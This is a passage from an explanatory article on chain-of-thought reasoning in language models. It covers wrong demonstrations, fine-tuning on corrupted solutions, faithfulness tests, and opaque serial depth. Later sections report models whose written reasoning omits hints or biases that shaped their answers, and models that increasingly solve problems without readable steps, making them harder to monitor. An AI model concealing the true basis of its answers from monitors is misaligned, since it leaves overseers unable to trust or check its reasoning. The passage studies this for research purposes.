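Correct examples can also mislead a model in other ways. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues gave reasoning models high-quality solutions to similar problems as examples. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the example problem and copied steps from the example's solution. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026),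 Qiu, Peng and colleagues found that correct examples could lower accuracy when they contained irrelevant facts or numbers, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

Whether an example is correct therefore doesn't determine whether it helps or harms. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that validity is only one of several features of an example.

### Training on wrong solutions

Invalid reasoning might do more harm in supervised fine-tuning than in a prompt, because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it to imitate thousands of solutions.

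In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 4,618 long solutions from a separate reasoning model. These solutions include false starts, checks and corrections. The team changed the content of the solutions in some versions and the order of the steps in others. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

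| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, then 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 |
| Correct, then 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| Correct, then all digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Correct, then all steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Solutions with wrong answers kept about two thirds of the gain, and solutions in which 70% of the digits were random kept over half. Shuffling the steps removed all of the gain, even though each step was still correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than its content. Coherence was similarly important in the 2022 prompting experiments. But content does matter at the extreme, since the model became almost useless when all the digits were random.

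The loss from training on wrong answers may be even smaller than it looks. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model scored 40% after training on correct solutions and 30% after training on wrong ones. That exam has only 30 questions, so the difference is three questions.

Training a model on a stronger model's wrong solutions can improve its reasoning more than training it on correct human-written ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) gives two reasons for this. Model-written solutions are closer to what the trained model would write itself, and a solution that ends in a wrong answer may still contain mostly good reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Fine-tuning on 25,778 wrong solutions alone gave several models most of the improvement they got from 22,222 correct ones.

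Deliberate errors did much more damage in a study of a smaller model. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions. They inserted a mistake, such as a wrong operation or an invented number, and usually carried it through to the final answer. They measured pass@2, the share of questions the model gets right in at least one of two attempts.

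Accuracy was 43.61% after training on correct solutions and averaged 13.80% across several kinds of corruption when all the solutions were corrupted. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer lowered accuracy most, and wrong reasoning with the right answer lowered it least. This may help explain why invalid examples in prompts do so little harm, since most of them also end in the right answer.

The model and the errors probably both contribute to the difference from Li and colleagues' result. Their model was about 30 times larger and already good at mathematics, and it learned from natural attempts that were probably sound in many places. OLMo-2-1B started with less mathematical ability, and every solution it was given in the worst condition contained a planted error.

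Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. This brought accuracy back to about 60%, regardless of how corrupted the earlier fine-tuning data had been. The worst corrupted starting point ended less than 2 points below the correct one. The model was still learning from accurate information, because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to check attempts against, though not correct solutions to imitate.

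Some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning still helped. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 35.00%. When Misra and colleagues first fine-tuned it on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.30%. With eight similar examples whose sums were correct, it reached 60.93%. Training on false sums is unlikely to work better than training on true ones, so the gap between these two scores suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run.

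The improvement over 35.00% is too large to dismiss in this way, but much of it seems to come from better formatting. The scoring program accepted only answers written in one exact form, and without fine-tuning the model formatted its solutions badly. With 32 attempts per question, reinforcement learning alone solved 80.1% of questions, and the other methods scored less than 10 points higher. The eight false sums probably showed the model how to lay out a solution, and it learned correct reasoning from the rewards.

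### When validity matters

Neither recognition nor learning explains all of these results, but together they suggest when an example's reasoning has to be valid. This probably depends most on how well the model already knows the task. Given a few invalid examples of a familiar task, a model can mostly use its own method, but if it has to get the method from the prompt, even three bad examples can remove nearly all the benefit. The contrast between base-9 addition and the command task suggests that errors are especially harmful when they resemble a habit the model already has.

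A larger number of invalid examples can override what the model learned in training, although there is less evidence for this, and it comes mainly from errors that follow a simple rule. A stronger model has less need of examples on familiar tasks, so bad ones do little harm. But it is also better at learning from examples, so bad ones may reduce its accuracy more on an unfamiliar task.

Whether a model reads the examples or trains on them matters less than one might expect. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions can do lasting damage, particularly to a small model, but a capable model can still learn a lot from long solutions that contain errors. Under most of these conditions, the 2023 experiment carried little risk of harm. Codex read only three examples per task, it could already do many of the tasks to some extent, and the invalid examples all ended in the right answer.

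## Whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation

Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the reasoning in the prompt. They did not alter the reasoning Codex wrote in reply or examine the computation inside the model. Codex may well have written sound steps despite the bad examples, as Wang and colleagues' model mostly did, and relied on them to reach its answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's written reasoning has no effect on its answers.

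### Validity and faithfulness

Written reasoning is valid if its steps follow from the question and from each other, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that already has an answer could write a correct derivation of it, which would be valid but unfaithful. Conversely, if Codex had applied the rule about English negatives from its Boolean example, writing that rule down would have been faithful but invalid.

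A reader can check validity by comparing the text with the question, but faithfulness is much harder to check because a model's computation consists of billions of arithmetic operations that nobody can read directly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds another link, from the written reasoning to the person or program that monitors it, and treats each link as having its own limits.

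### Editing a model's own reasoning

One indirect test of faithfulness is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model usually wrote three to six sentences before choosing an answer.

The researchers first cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems from the AQuA benchmark, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

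They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When they changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model must have been using the text, since changing that step made its answer wrong.

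The table gives results for five of the tasks. A sensitivity score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that they changed it more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
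| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model's answers can evidently depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

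Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing it with dots gave no improvement over writing nothing, as Wei and colleagues had found in 2022, so the benefit did not come from extra computing time alone. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same. This makes it unlikely that the original wording carried useful hidden information.

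Larger models relied less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on addition, reasoning changed answers less often when models were larger and when sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues call this a decline in faithfulness, which seems slightly too strong. If a model can answer 96% of easy science questions without writing anything, the text has little opportunity to change its answers, but it could still accurately describe how the model reached them.

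The team acknowledged that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, and that they could not independently observe the model's internal process. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is a later attempt to do so, combining the same kind of corruption with measurements of the model's internal states.

Models that write much longer reasoning also produce a lot of unnecessary text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and co-authors of open reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The remaining steps, still a large share, did affect the answers.

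### Influences the text leaves out

Even when a model uses its written reasoning, the text may omit something else that shaped the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving a model worked examples that biased it towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model gave that answer, but its written reasoning gave other grounds for it and never mentioned the bias.

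*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), in which models used hints that they did not mention. The problem therefore also affects newer models that reason at length.

A worked example in the 2023 experiment could therefore have influenced an answer in a way that the model's text did not reveal. Reading Codex's outputs would have shown whether its steps were valid, but not everything that its answers depended on. Even if the text omitted an influence, the steps it did include may still have affected the answer.

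### Mazes with the wrong search logs

Reasoning written in ordinary language is too ambiguous for a program to check every step reliably. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the models wrote a log of a standard search procedure called A*, which repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The log records each cell that the search adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes exploring, so a program can replay it and find any illegal step.

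The team trained some models on correct logs and others on logs swapped between mazes, so each log described a search through a different maze from the one it was paired with. The paths were always correct. The next table gives the share of mazes in which the models found a path to the goal.

| Mazes used in training | Log used in training | Same type of maze (%) | New, cave-like mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
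| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet in these comparisons they did at least as well as models trained on correct logs. Their logs cannot have helped by recording a search of the maze being solved. The models trained on correct logs may have done poorly because they often kept writing until they ran out of space and never produced a path. The swapped logs may also have provided extra computation, but the experiment doesn't identify how.

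The models trained on correct logs sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid log. This was rare on familiar mazes without loops, where 97.7% of the successful paths came with a valid log. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on shorter searches and tested it on longer ones. The share of its successful paths that came with a valid log fell from 87.9% on familiar lengths to 51.8% on the longest. A single illegal step makes a log of several thousand tokens invalid, so many of the invalid logs may have been largely correct.

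Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths regardless of what the logs contained, made the paths more accurate without reliably improving the logs. For the model trained on correct logs of mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of successful paths that had valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The recovery in accuracy that Misra and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that their model's steps had become valid.

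### Arithmetic that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar experiment on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands. The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, or 21. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the whole marsh has 21 × 16 = 14. A program can check whether every step uses the right quantities.

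The team trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. A model trained only on correct steps answered 98.8% of the 15-operation problems correctly, and 0.5% of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning.

This doesn't mean the model ignored its text in nearly a third of those cases. Of the 750 invalid solutions with right answers at 23 operations, 377 contained a step with wrong inputs that didn't affect the answer. Usually the error left the value unchanged, or a later multiplication by zero removed its effect. The written numbers still led to the right answer, so the model may have relied on them. Another 352 solutions did not follow the required format, which makes them harder to interpret.

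Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged reasoning. In some versions they swapped the steps between problems, as in the maze study. In others they jumbled the words and symbols in only the opening sentences.

| Reasoning used in training | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
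| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences jumbled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped steps scored 82%, while a model trained to give only the answer scored 88%, so the swapped text did not help. Many of these problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On the longer ones, both models did little better than the roughly 15% that a model would score by always answering 0.

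Partly jumbled text was much more useful. With 30% of the sentences jumbled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% without reasoning, although none of the model's solutions passed the checker. Written text can therefore greatly improve a model's accuracy without being a valid derivation. But these solutions were not meaningless, since they ended in ordinary steps.

Puduppully and colleagues also caution against reading too much into concise reasoning. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM wrote only the steps a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully's team changed the question at the end of some problems, the model sometimes carried on towards the quantity the original question had asked for. In problems with many irrelevant statements, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% at 20 operations.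 Some of the apparent planning was probably a habit from training, though over 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

### Where the two studies disagree

Swapped text greatly raised accuracy in the maze study but not in the arithmetic study. The results also differed on unfamiliar problems. Models trained on swapped logs did better in the cave-like mazes than models trained on correct ones, but in longer arithmetic problems swapped steps barely helped, while correct steps still helped a great deal.

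Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of difficulty differ. The new mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems required more operations, many of which depended on earlier results. Relevant text may matter only when a problem needs a longer sequence of steps than the model can carry out internally. A good test would be to train maze models on swapped logs and then give them mazes that require much longer searches.

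### Text as working memory

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a limit. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers cannot return to earlier ones within the same pass. To continue a calculation from the first layer, the model has to write a token and read it back in, as a person writes down an intermediate result.

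Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Only operations that must happen in sequence add to it. For example, a model can add eight numbers in three rounds, because it can add the pairs in each round at the same time. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

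For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and *D* numbers representing each token inside the network, the depth grows at most in proportion to

*L* × (log *T* + log *D*)

The depth of a single pass therefore grows very slowly as the text gets longer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on this depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the text length in tokens. At the maximum text length, that is 11,662 elementary operations. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens can make 1,000 such passes in sequence, as long as the tokens carry forward the results it needs.

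This is a good reason to think that a model sometimes uses its written reasoning to compute the answer. It fits the arithmetic results and Lanham and colleagues' finding that the model relied most on its text in algebra, where it did worst without written reasoning. But the argument applies only to problems that need enough sequential steps, and a model can do a lot of unwritten computation in the several thousand operations it performs per token. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text is valid or that a person would understand it correctly.

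The limit depends on the model's design. If a model fed its internal state back into itself instead of a word, the unreadable chain of operations would grow with every step. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the length of this chain has grown slowly across open models in recent years, but that such designs could increase it greatly.

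### When dots are enough

Text can also help when it contains no intermediate results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to produce rows of dots in place of reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues report that the dots worked almost as well as written steps on one artificial task, similar to finding three numbers in a list that add up to a target.

This is compatible with the argument about serial depth. A model can check many combinations of numbers at once, and each extra dot adds capacity for this. But identical dots cannot pass the result of one step to the next, and training with them did not reproduce the benefits of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The models that Wei and Lanham tested gained almost nothing from dots, perhaps because nobody had trained them to use dots.

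The maze models may have used their swapped logs somewhat like dots. That would explain how irrelevant text could help so much, but neither team tested this explanation.

### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of both the maze and the arithmetic studies, thinks written reasoning should not be read as a record of thought. He told Quanta Magazine that the text works more like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter if they bring up something useful. He thinks models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He accepts that models solve hard problems and disputes only the explanation of how they do it.

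Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. When asked about an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the published reasoning. He also dismissed the results of some earlier critical experiments as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models.

Kambhampati is right that a correct answer and a plausible text don't establish how a model works. His group's experiments show this clearly, but they mainly used small models trained on a single artificial task, and they measured whether the reasoning was valid, which is different from whether it reflects the model's computation. His mumbling analogy fits the mazes better than the longer arithmetic problems, where the content of the steps mattered a lot.

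Bubeck's claims about what the models can do are well supported, and a model would probably need its text as working memory to produce a long original proof. But success alone doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful or humanlike, and the published version was a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. The evidence best supports an intermediate view, that models often compute with the text they write but that the text is an incomplete and sometimes misleading account of that computation.

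Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve this ability. They expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what models are doing as the models become more capable.
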